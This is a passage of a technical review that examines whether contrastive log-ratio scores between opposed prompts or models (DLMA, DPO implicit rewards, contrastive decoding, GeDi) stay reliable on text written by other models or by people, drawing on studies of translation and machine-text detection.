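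With prompted weights, 75.9% of Llama-2's answers were safe, one point more than the 74.9% with a weight of 1 for every token. That is a fairer baseline than random weights, which left only 21% of answers safe. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompts have some ability to estimate a token's importance, but they describe the random weights as numbers between the two cut-offs, −0.5 and 1.5. Taken literally, and if the draws were uniform, this means a quarter of the weights were negative. Training would then have pushed the model away from those tokens in winning answers and toward them in losing ones, so the low score is unsurprising.

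Some of the numbers look like copying errors. In the Llama-2 results, the row for the prompts repeats the row for TDPO, an earlier token-level variant of DPO, in every column except the win rates, eight in all. The version published at ICLR 2025 has the same repetition. The 75.9% above is affected and may belong to TDPO. The safe shares on HH for the two trained contrasts are also 81.4% and 92.6% with both Llama-2 and Mistral, which would be an odd coincidence. The exact safe shares are therefore less trustworthy, but the conclusion about prompts still holds, because the win rates and the Mistral row differ from TDPO's and support it.

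### Does the mismatch explain the failure?

According to Liu and colleagues, the prompts fail because the answers in the datasets follow a different distribution from the scoring model's own output, which makes the prompted contrast less accurate. To test this, they had the model write new pairs under opposed prompts, as in RLCD, and trained on those. The share of safe answers with Llama-2 was as follows:

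| Training pairs | Plain DPO | RLCD | Prompted weights | DPO-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing PKU-SafeRLHF answers | 74.4% | not tested | 75.9% | 96.7% |
| Model's own answers | 49.8% | 57.8% | 68.3% | 81.3% |

The model gained 18.5 points from the prompted weights on its own text, compared with 1.5 points on the existing answers. The mismatch explanation predicts this difference, which also matches the jump in the DLMA accuracy table.

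However, the two rows differ in more than who wrote the text. Raters labeled the existing pairs, whereas in the new pairs the positive prompt's answer wins by definition. The opposed prompts that produce the new pairs are also used to compute the weights, so a high weight marks the tokens most typical of the positive prompt, in an answer that prompt produced. Training harder on those tokens makes the model behave more as if it always had the positive prompt. If that prompt makes answers safer, the share of safe answers will rise even if the weights are a poor guide to which words are harmful.

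Two more runs would have separated these explanations. In one, the model would write pairs of answers under an ordinary prompt and people would label them. In the other, a different model would write the pairs under the opposed prompts. If authorship matters most, the prompted weights should help in the first run and fail in the second.

The existing data might already allow a version of this test. Liu and colleagues cite the later release of PKU-SafeRLHF. If they trained on it, splitting the results by the model that wrote each answer, as suggested for DLMA, would also test their explanation.

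Training results are also a risky measure of how accurate the weights are, as the last two columns of the table show. Where the model wrote its own pairs, the label records only which prompt produced each answer. The prompted log-ratio is the best possible test of that, as long as sampling and scoring use the same probabilities, so a contrast trained on those labels can at most match it. Yet the trained contrast's weights led to 81.3% safe answers, compared with 68.3% for the prompts' weights. If the trained contrast learned from the new pairs, as the method implies, something other than accuracy about which prompt produced each answer must make its weights better for training. Perhaps training on many questions averages out the prompts' quirks on each one. The trained models may also differ more from each other, which would give more extreme weights and a stronger training signal. Shuffling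 each answer's weights among its tokens would test this second explanation, because it keeps the spread of the weights but breaks their link to particular tokens.

Training on the model's own answers did not make up for the lack of human labels either. With weights from prompted contrasts, it produced a model that gave fewer safe answers than one trained with plain DPO on the existing human-labeled data.

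### How DPO turns a log-ratio into a reward

The success of the DPO-trained contrast raises the question of whether training cures the log-ratio's trouble with other-source text. The derivation of DPO gives some reason for hope. The implicit reward rests on a claim that still needs a proof, namely that the best model for a reward r is π*(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. "Best" here means the model π that does most to

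maximize: average of r(y) over π − β KL(π, reference)

Solving the formula for r and substituting the result turns this into β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π. It is greatest when the divergence is zero, so the best model is indeed π*. With the implicit reward in place of r, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π(y₁) / reference(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂) / reference(y₂)]).

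DPO adjusts π until this formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. A prompted log-ratio has the same form but is not fitted to any choices.

Swapping the winning and losing answers makes DPO fit −r instead of r. In the ideal case, subtracting the reversed model's log-probability from the forward model's gives 2r/β plus a constant. This doubling of the reward may be why the DPO pair did better than the fine-tuned pair. On the Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues found a wider gap in quality between forward and reversed DPO than between the model fine-tuned on good summaries and the one fine-tuned on bad ones.

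But the trained contrasts had an advantage unrelated to this algebra, because they learned from the same answers and labels that they then weighted. Win rates of around 80% show that a fitted ratio is useful on the text used to fit it, but not whether it is useful on new text.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by measuring accuracy. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on preference data, either with DPO, which gives an implicit reward, or as explicit reward models, in which an extra layer on top of the language model outputs a single number for the whole answer.

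The explicit model and the implicit reward performed about equally on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model winning 52% of the comparisons. The explicit model won more than 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five settings where the training and test data differed, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Those figures show the gap between the implicit and explicit rewards, and they understate how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar data. Across the nine combinations of model and training set in Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the implicit reward loses an average of about 13 points between familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the explicit one about 10. Gemma 2B trained on HH, for instance, drops from 70.8% with either reward to 59.7% with the implicit one and 64.1% with the explicit one. Some of the loss may come from harder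 pairs or noisier labels in the unfamiliar datasets, which would hurt both kinds of reward.

The results on familiar data matter just as much for the prompted score, because they show that a log-ratio can rank text written by other models if training has fitted the ratio to similar text. Other language models wrote most of the answers in these datasets, yet the implicit rewards of Gemma and Mistral ranked 71% to 82% of the held-out pairs correctly.

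HH, however, is hard for almost any model that hasn't trained on it. After Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, its implicit reward ranked 52.4% of HH pairs correctly and its explicit reward 54.2%. That is no better than RLCD's preference models did on harmlessness. A prompted score near chance on such data may be due as much to the dataset as to the prompts.

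In one of the five settings, Lin and colleagues kept the questions and changed only the models that answered them. They trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, in which several models answer each question, and tested it on new answers to UltraFeedback questions by two versions of Llama-3 8B. GPT-4 judged which answers were better. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one, so a change in which model writes the answers can matter even to a trained ratio.

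In a last experiment, Gemma 2B, after a round of DPO, wrote eight answers to each new question. The answers that scored best and worst under either the implicit or the explicit reward were used for further training. Over two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one. In the first round at least, the implicit reward came from the same model that wrote the answers, so scoring a model's own text didn't close the gap between the two rewards.

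### Why wording matters so much

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward can recognize good answers even when its model can't write them. (Yong Lin also led the previous study.) This rules out an obvious explanation for why implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones, which is that raising the probability of good answers requires a model that can write them, often a harder task than recognizing them. They trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit each point exactly once. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but the model never wrote a correct route.

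This works because the reward depends on a ratio, so it can be used to grade answers that the trained model would almost never produce. For example, if training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by ten, the correct answers score well even if their probability only rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to individual tokens instead. They worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another answer, assuming that training leaves the model's internal representations fixed. For an explicit reward, the change depends on whether that answer's representation is more like the winner's or the loser's. Since representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the winner should gain too. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the same tokens appear. The gain carries over when the tokens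 match, but different tokens can reverse it, especially when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

The problem is easy to see when answers are one token long. The log-probability of such an answer is the model's raw score for the token minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token. The normalizing terms cancel in the difference between a winner and a loser, so training adjusts only the raw scores of those two tokens. Tokens absent from the training data keep their old raw scores, so they all get the same implicit reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking these tokens stays at chance level, 0.5, however long training lasts. Under the same assumptions, an explicit reward can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good from bad.

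With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit reward stayed perfect, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Training that favored certain words for "yes" had made other words for "yes" less likely than words for "no".

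They then ran larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They tested the models trained on mathematics with a second set of mathematics problems instead.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
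| General chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit reward fell from near-perfect accuracy to guessing on a different set of mathematics problems, while the explicit reward stayed as accurate as before. In the third row, however, the implicit reward led by ten points on a new subject, and Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this. They also find a large gap on the same chat dataset where Lin and colleagues found only a small one with Gemma and Mistral, so the size of the effect depends on the models or the details of training. The results support the conclusion that an unfamiliar subject and unfamiliar wording are different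 problems, and that implicit rewards are especially bad at handling unfamiliar wording.

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), gives a similar result. It pairs answers that seven language models wrote in contrasting styles with requests that each suit one of the styles, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Zhou and Li compared two Tulu 3 models built on the same Llama-3.1 8B. The explicit reward model picked the fitting answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO model's implicit reward picked it in 55.4%. With four answers to choose from, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 39.3% and 31.1%. Sensitivity to wording makes it harder for a reward to identify the requested style.

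Razin and colleagues' theory concerns training on pairs, so it doesn't directly prove anything about prompts. However, wordings also compete for probability in a prompted ratio. Under each prompt, the probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, so a prompt that makes one polite opening more likely must make some other openings less likely. Suppose "Sorry" opens an answer with probability 0.6 under the harmless prompt and 0.2 under the harmful one, while "Unfortunately" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. A refusal that starts with "Sorry" then gains 1.10 on its first token, while an equally good refusal that starts with "Unfortunately" loses 0.69.

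If the scoring model nearly always refuses with "Sorry", this flaw will rarely appear in its own text. It will appear in the text of a model with different habits, so the score will seem to depend on who wrote the answer. Paraphrasing would distinguish this flaw from a real dependence on the author. A second model could rewrite the answers that people labeled for DLMA, keeping their meaning. If the pair score's agreement with the labels then fell from 80% toward 50%, much of the original agreement depended on familiar wording.

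## Likelihood comparisons on human-written text

Few studies have directly tested the prompt log-ratio on human-written answers. DLMA's test used answers written by language models in both its datasets. The closest evidence comes from research on other problems, mainly classifying reviews, testing translation systems and detecting machine-written text.

### Reviews scored after opposite openings

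Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) come closest to a direct test in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. They gave GPT-2 a pair of opposite phrases, such as "It was great" and "It was terrible", and measured how probable a review was after each. They then labeled the review according to which phrase made it more probable. This is the same as taking the sign of a prompt log-ratio, with short phrases in place of instructions.

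Without labeled examples, the method correctly classified 77.1% and 74.3% of the reviews in two sets of movie reviews, and 65.8% of electronics reviews. These are averages over four wordings of the phrases, and accuracy on electronics with the worst wording was 60.2%. With 16 labeled examples placed before the review, the averages rose to between 80% and 85%.

So a log-ratio can still work on text that a person wrote. But sentiment is an easier target than quality, because reviewers usually state the opinion that the phrase describes, while the writer of a harmful answer rarely says that it is harmful. A rave review should also score as positive whether it is argued well or badly.

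### Minimal pairs in translation

Researchers often test language models with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In translation tests, the correct sentence is usually a human translation, called the reference, and the incorrect one is the same sentence with an error added.

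The sentences in each pair have to be similar because probability depends on what a sentence is about as well as on whether it is correct. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons at once. If both sentences express the same message, the message's probability largely cancels in the comparison, and the remaining difference mostly reflects the error.

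Even a close pair supports only a narrow conclusion. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) cautions that the test shows which of two given translations is more probable, and that the system might produce neither. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading this can be. They tested English–German systems for two errors that they almost never make: replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), and using the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative. They also tested for two that do occur, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

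Each test had two versions, one built from human references and one from machine translations. A large translation model and a small one trained on its output (a distilled model) scored the sentences in both versions by average log-probability per token. The table shows how often each model gave the correct sentence the higher score.

| Error | Large model, human text | Large model, machine text | Distilled model, human text | Distilled model, machine text |
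|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong case | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Omitted clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

The distilled model doesn't write "Ding" for one noun in twenty, although the human-text results suggest that it does. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text for predicting what a model will write. They still consider human-written pairs useful for testing how well a model handles unexpected text. Researchers continue to alter reference translations, as in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

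One of their examples shows how the ranking goes wrong. In the English sentence, a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The human translator chose "Gremium" for the committee and "Personalie" for the appointment, both good but less expected than the model's own "Ausschuss" and "Ernennung". The human translation scored −3.61, and the version with "Ding" in place of "Personalie" scored −2.34, so the wrong sentence ranked higher. Starting from the machine translation, the correct sentence scored −0.09 and the one with "Ding" scored −1.25.

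### Familiar text from another system

The machine translations in this experiment came from four commercial services, not from the tested models, yet accuracy rose on every error. In the committee example, Amazon's translation matches the tested model's preferred translation word for word, so a score computed from the words alone is the same for both.

Vamvas and Sennrich measured how familiar the text was by subtracting the average log-probability of the preferred sentence in each pair from that of the model's own best translation. For the large model, the gap was 1.2 to 1.3 on human text and 0.3 to 0.4 on machine text. A gap of 1.2 means that a typical token is about 3.3 times less probable than in the model's own translation. For the distilled model, which lost more accuracy on human text on every error, the gaps were 2.5 to 2.8 and 0.7 to 1.1. (They warn against comparing gaps between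 models, because score differences don't necessarily mean the same thing in each.)

Part of the gain may come from dropping hard cases. They removed machine translations that they couldn't check automatically against the human ones, which cut the wrong-case test from 3,404 pairs to 635 in the released version. But the "Ding" test didn't shrink, and the omitted-clause test shrank only from 1,104 pairs to 1,025, with the large model still gaining 12 points on the omitted-clause test.

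Better models also narrow the difference. A stronger group of translation models reached at least 97.5% on human text for six of the eight errors in the released tests. Human wording makes likelihood comparisons less reliable, but in translation they are still far better than chance.

Unlike a minimal pair, the prompt log-ratio keeps the text fixed and changes the context. An unusual word like "Personalie" cancels out of the ratio if it is equally improbable under both prompts. Unusual words distort the comparison when the prompts affect their probabilities differently, and these translation tests can't show whether they do.

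In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) looked for omissions by scoring the same translation twice, first given the full source sentence and then with a phrase deleted from the source. If a German translation leaves out "after landing", it should be more probable when the English source lacks those words too.

They tested this on translations from other machine systems, in which people had marked the errors. Among segments with a marked omission, the method detected 18.8% for English–German and 62.0% for Chinese–English. Only about a quarter of the segments it flagged had a marked omission, but its balance of precision and recall was better than that of a model trained for the task. They excluded human translations, so this too is evidence about text from other sources in general and not about human writing. The two contexts also differ by a single phrase,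 which leaves much less room for style drift than "be harmless" and "be harmful" do.

### Log-ratios that detect machine-written text

Most detectors of machine-written text are built to detect whatever distinguishes one source from another, which is the opposite of a quality score's purpose. Some of the best detectors in 2026 use log-ratios.

One of them uses the implicit reward itself. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from DLMA's) computes it for a model tuned to follow instructions, with its base model, which has only learned to predict text, as the reference. Using a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, this method distinguished human from machine text with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the three main parts of DetectRL, a detection benchmark. Two ordinary reward models scored only 0.45 to 0.51. So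 this log-ratio reveals the source of a text, which a score can fail to do even if it measures preference.

EchoPrompt, which Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, adds a context to the same contrast. The context, c, tells the model that it is a helpful assistant and that what follows is its response to a user's request. The score of a text with n tokens is

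score = average over tokens 2 to n of [log P_tuned(token | c, earlier tokens) − log P_base(token | earlier tokens)].

Using Llama-3 8B, it reached an AUC of about 0.99 on the same three parts of DetectRL, 0.92 on the RealDet benchmark and 0.89 on the RAID benchmark. It also averaged 0.99 on HC3, which pairs people's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The HC3 result is the most relevant here, because a reward often has to compare answers to the same question.

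EchoPrompt changes both the model and the context, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the context contributes. To isolate the context's effect, Bao and colleagues used the same base model with and without the assistant context and measured the change in average log-probability per token. On DetectRL texts from several domains, the average change with the Llama-3.2 3B base model was −0.038 for human text and +0.039 for machine text. With Qwen2.5 3B, the changes were +0.006 and +0.038. The change was higher for machine text in all eight comparisons, across four models and two parts of the benchmark.

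The effect depends only partly on what the context means. On a separate part of HC3, used to choose the wording, system prompts gave an average AUC of 0.87, but strings of random characters still gave 0.80. Much of that must come from the contrast between the tuned and base models. EchoPrompt is also much weaker with some scorers. With the Qwen2.5 3B pair, its AUC was 0.76 on the multi-domain part of DetectRL and 0.63 on RealDet. On text from models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which don't write as chat assistants, it fell to 0.83 even with Llama-3 8B.

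### Subtracting the expected effect of context

A second detector uses one model throughout and no written prompt. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each token twice, once given all the earlier text and once given only the last few tokens. In their main tests, the short context is a single token. Let p be the model's distribution over the next token with the full context, and q its distribution with the short one. Then

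gain = log p(token) − log q(token)
deviation = gain − KL(p, q).

The KL divergence is the average gain when the next token comes from p, so the deviation averages zero on the scorer's own distribution. For a source with a different distribution r, the average is

KL(r, q) − KL(r, p) − KL(p, q).

The first two terms are the average log-ratio for a third source, as derived earlier, and the last is the expected gain.

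Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the full context and 0.5 each under the short one. Their gains are 0.47 and −0.92, and the expected gain is 0.19. A writer who picks the first token 90% of the time has an average deviation of +0.14, while one who picks it 60% of the time has an average deviation of −0.28. Neither deviation depends on which token is the better choice.

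The detector adds up the deviations and divides the sum by the standard deviation expected under the model. With the base model Falcon-7B as the scorer, the AUC on three benchmarks of human and machine text was 0.94 (GEN), 0.92 (DetectRL-X) and 0.98 (HART). Without the subtraction, it was 0.58, 0.59 and 0.66. The prompt log-ratio has no such correction, so these results don't imply that it would separate sources as sharply.

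They also suggest that human text isn't always the less familiar kind. On GEN, human texts averaged 0.06, close to the value expected for the scorer's own output, while machine texts averaged 4.57. When Tang and colleagues switched to the instruction-tuned version of Falcon, the human average rose to 1.49 and the machine average barely changed. Which source looks unusual clearly depends on the scorer, although an average near zero doesn't prove that the distributions match, because differences can cancel.

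Surface style doesn't fully explain the signal either. HART includes human drafts that a model edited, and machine drafts that a model, a software tool or a person rewrote to sound human. Across all the texts, the detector's AUC was 0.89 for identifying whether a human or a machine wrote the draft, but only 0.66 for identifying whether the final wording was human or machine in style.

### When a source signal distorts a quality score

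A log-ratio between contexts can thus carry information about who wrote a text. If the helpful/harmful ratio does too, it will be biased whenever the answers come from different sources. The gap of 0.077 per token that Bao and colleagues found with Llama-3.2 3B adds up to 23 points over 300 tokens, which is more than many of DLMA's pair scores. A reward with that much bias would score a mediocre chatbot answer above a good human one.

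The real bias could be much smaller, because the detectors compare an assistant context with none, or a long context with a short one, whereas "be harmless" and "be harmful" both address an assistant. Any boost that both prompts give to assistant-like text cancels out of the gap. Some bias may remain if the harmful prompt moves the model further from its usual style, but none of these studies measured that. Scoring the HC3 answers under opposed prompts would be an easy way to measure it.

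None of this shows that the ratio fails when people wrote both answers. A detector's AUC measures how well its score separates human from machine text, and it could be 1 even if the same score also ranked human answers perfectly by quality. If human authorship lowers every score by about the same amount, the pair score barely changes, as with the casual answers in the earlier invented example. But people write differently, and someone who naturally writes like a chatbot could gain an undeserved advantage.

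## Contrastive decoding and its limit on which tokens may be compared

Contrastive decoding performs the same kind of subtraction as the prompt log-ratio, but uses it to write text. At each step, it takes the log-probability of every possible next token under a strong language model, subtracts the token's log-probability under a weak one, and favors the tokens with the largest difference. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that favoring the largest differences produces nonsense unless the decoder first rules out improbable tokens. A scorer can't rule them out because it scores text that already exists.

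### Subtracting a weak model from a strong one

The method relies on small models making the same mistakes as large ones, only more often. Both tend to repeat themselves and wander off topic. In one example, a 13-billion-parameter model puts much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already used, and only 0.1 on the correct answer, "1961". A 125-million-parameter model from the same family favors the repeated words even more, so subtracting its log-probabilities from the larger model's gives "1961" the highest score.

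Li and colleagues had models continue Wikipedia articles, news reports and stories for 256 tokens. Human raters preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the more probable tokens. They preferred the contrastive text for fluency 1.4 times as often.

The subtraction helps only if the weak model is worse in the relevant way. When Li and colleagues used the smaller model as the strong side, the text got worse. On summarization, subtracting a small model trained to summarize gave worse results than subtracting nothing, because the small model's most probable summaries are already good. The same condition applies to opposed prompts, where the difference between the two sides has to be one of quality.

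### Two failures and a mask

Li and colleagues identify two problems with the raw difference. First, absurd tokens can score highest. In the example above, the strong model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the difference in log-probability is 10.6, the highest of any token. Second, obvious tokens can score too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is only 0.0006 and almost any bad continuation can score higher.

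Their remedy is a mask that admits a token only if its probability under the strong model is at least a tenth of the top token's. An invented example shows the effect, with other tokens sharing the remaining probability:

| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Difference in log-probability | Passes the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier word | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 | Yes |
| Correct new word | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.10 | Yes |
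| Nonsense | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | +4.61 | No |

Without the mask, the nonsense token easily gets the highest score, although the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.0001. The top token has a probability of 0.6, so the mask excludes every token below a tenth of that, 0.06, and the decoder chooses the correct word. The mask also solves the "unicorn" problem. If one token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.099, so the decoder has to choose the obvious one.

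Removing the mask lowered the text's MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01.

### Why a scorer can't use the mask

A decoder can replace a token that the mask rejects, but a scorer using the same mask would have to give the whole answer a score of minus infinity if any token were rejected. If each token had a 5% chance of falling outside the mask, only about 0.6% of 100-token answers would get a finite score. The prompt log-ratio therefore uses no mask, so a single "NetMessage" token would add 10.6 to it, about a quarter of DLMA's cap of 40.

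A scorer has one advantage over a decoder, which is that it scores only the tokens the author chose. A decoder compares every token in the vocabulary at every step, so it will include any nonsense token in its comparison. How often the scored text contains tokens with misleading ratios depends on its source. If the strong model in the table writes the text, the nonsense token adds an average of 0.0001 × 4.61, or about 0.0005, per step. If another author naturally uses the word one time in a hundred, the same ratio adds an average of 0.046 per step, a hundred times as much.

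For text sampled from the negative model, large misleading scores can occur only so often. The average of P₊(y)/P₋(y) over that model's answers is at most 1, since the sum of P₋(y) × P₊(y)/P₋(y) is a sum of P₊(y). A score above 10 means a ratio above about 22,000, so at most one answer in 22,000 can score that high. This limit doesn't apply to text from a third source, including the same model under a neutral prompt. That is a reason to expect more errors on unfamiliar text, though the limit concerns mistakes about the text's source, not its quality.

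Li and colleagues also computed the log-ratio for finished Wikipedia passages, with no mask. The average per token was 0.62 for human text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.21 for repetitive text. Ordinary log-probability reversed this order, from −0.79 per token for the repetitive text to −3.20 for the human text. So an unmasked log-ratio can rank text by quality even when people wrote some of it, at least on average and when one of the texts is very bad.

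But the choice of models probably explains much of this success. The formula for a third source gives human text a positive score when the strong model is closer to human writing than the weak one is. Models are trained to predict human writing, so large ones do it better than small ones. Nothing comparable brings a model closer to good human answers under the prompt "be harmless" than under "be harmful". Li and colleagues describe the best text under their objective as the text most distinguishable as the strong model's, which is also a claim about source.

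Sampled text contains improbable tokens too. The sampled passages averaged a log-probability of −2.93 per token, or a typical probability of about 5%, compared with 4% for the human passages. A token distorts a log-ratio when the two sides give it different probabilities for no good reason. This is likely to happen with improbable tokens, but low probability alone doesn't cause the distortion.

### Control codes and opposed prompts

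GeDi, the system that Krause and colleagues built from labelled movie reviews, came before contrastive decoding and handles the problem differently. Its small model reads a control code, a word for the positive or negative label, before the text. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text so far belongs to the positive class. With t tokens written, the formula is

P(positive | text) = σ(b + (a / t) × [log P(text | positive) − log P(text | negative)])

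where a is a scale that the model learns in training and b allows for one class being more common. Dividing by t makes the result much less extreme. A log-ratio of 20 over 100 tokens would normally mean near-certainty, but with a = 1 and b = 0 the formula gives 55%. The learned scale can make up for this by stretching the scores until they fit the labels.

GeDi chooses the next token by raising this class probability to the power of 30 and multiplying it by the probability that a separate, larger model assigns to the token. The multiplication partly acts as a mask, because a token with probability 0.0001 under the larger model starts with a weight 3,000 times smaller than one with probability 0.3. GeDi also filters out candidates with a low class probability, but that filter checks how well a token fits the label, not whether it makes sense.

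The steering worked on text generated by the larger model. On a five-point scale of positivity, raters scored book passages steered toward the positive label 3.65 on average and those steered toward the negative label 1.98. In a second test, GeDi reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2's text from 1.45 to below 1.2 on a three-point scale, with no loss of linguistic quality.

With the toxicity version, some samples stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues' explanation is that a text can always turn toxic later, so ending it early is the surest way to keep it in the non-toxic class. The harmlessness score therefore partly favored short text. They fixed this by setting b to 2, which builds in the assumption that the text is probably harmless from the start.

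Krause and colleagues also tested GeDi as a classifier of finished texts, using held-out movie reviews and two sets of logical inference problems. Training it partly to get the labels right, and not just to predict text, made it more accurate on all three but worse at predicting text. In preliminary experiments, they swapped the codes so that "positive" stood for negative reviews. The steering still worked, presumably because training had taught the model what each code meant, though they later found that choosing words that match the intended meaning can help. Without such training, a prompt's effect depends entirely on its wording.

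*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies some of that training to opposed prompts. Its method, adversarial contrastive decoding, converts a handwritten safe prompt and a handwritten harmful one into the numerical vectors that the model uses to represent words, then adjusts those vectors without changing the model. It trains the safe prompt to make refusals of harmful requests more probable and compliance less probable, and the harmful prompt to do the reverse. It also trains both on answers to harmless requests, so that the safe prompt doesn't lead the model to refuse everything. The training set has only 600 answers, all from one Llama-2 model without safety training.

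The decoder then ranks each token by

log P(token | safe prompt) − λ log P(token | harmful prompt)

with λ at about 0.4 or 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of harmful requests, and measured the share of answers that were harmless:

| Method | Average share of harmless answers |
|---|---|
| Handwritten safe prompt, no subtraction | 71.4% |
| Safe prompt minus handwritten harmful prompt | 84.4% |
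| Safe prompt minus no prompt | 85.4% |
| Optimized safe prompt minus optimized harmful prompt | 92.4% |

Subtracting the model's behavior under the handwritten harmful prompt did no better than subtracting its behavior with no system prompt. The wording "be harmful" seems to have added little to the contrast, perhaps because a few sentences don't change the model's behavior enough.

The safe side matters at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's predictions under the optimized harmful prompt from its predictions with no prompt, only 10% to 23% of the answers were harmless, across two models and three sets of requests. The subtraction pointed away from harm, but both sides were unsafe to begin with. A scorer built on this pair might still rank answers correctly, since ranking needs only a difference. Decoding results, good or poor, therefore don't establish whether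 a pair will make a good scorer.

Zhang and colleagues checked general ability on three of the weaker models and found little change on average, although one model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. They never used the two optimized prompts to score existing answers. Putting those prompts into DLMA's formula and repeating the test on PKU-SafeRLHF would show whether prompt wording caused the 51%. They tuned the prompts for all seven models on one model's answers, which is mildly encouraging because it means the tuning didn't depend on each model's own text.

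The λ in the formula also lets this decoder work without a strict mask. In the invented example, subtracting only half of the weak model's log-probability gives −0.40 for the repeated word, −0.05 for the correct one and −2.30 for the nonsense, so the correct word scores highest. Because the subtraction is partial, improbable tokens are still penalized. A token with a small enough probability under the harmful prompt would still score highest, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that safety fell again when λ became too large. DLMA's pair score subtracts the full log-probability, which corresponds to λ = 1.

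### The decoding score as a reward

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* makes the link to rewards explicit. It contrasts a model after DPO with the same model before DPO, so decoding favors a higher implicit reward. The paper aims to train a stronger model on a weaker model's answers, and contrastive decoding is meant to improve those answers first.

The paper's decoder mixes the log-ratio with the tuned model's ordinary log-probability. The mixture simplifies to the same formula as before, with the tuned model in place of the safe prompt and the untuned model in place of the harmful prompt. The decoder also keeps the one-tenth mask. The best settings were λ = 0.5 for a Qwen model and 0.6 for a Llama model, close to the values Zhang and colleagues recommend.

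Raising λ from 0 to 1 shows how far the log-ratio can be trusted. The implicit reward of the answers rose steadily over the whole range. Their rating by a separately trained reward model rose sharply up to about 0.5 and then roughly leveled off. The answers didn't get longer, so length can't explain the early gains. Beyond the halfway point, though, the decoder was finding answers with a higher log-ratio that were not clearly better. (The paper also offers a proof that more contrast always raises the implicit reward, but the proof replaces a fractional power of the tuned model's probability with the probability itself. The measurements are the better evidence.)

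Training on the contrastive answers helped a good deal. The table gives average win rates over two benchmarks, with a GPT-4 model as the judge and the paper's simpler variant, which only fine-tunes the stronger model on the weaker one's answers:

| Training of the stronger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary answers from the tuned weak model | 35.9% | 27.2% |
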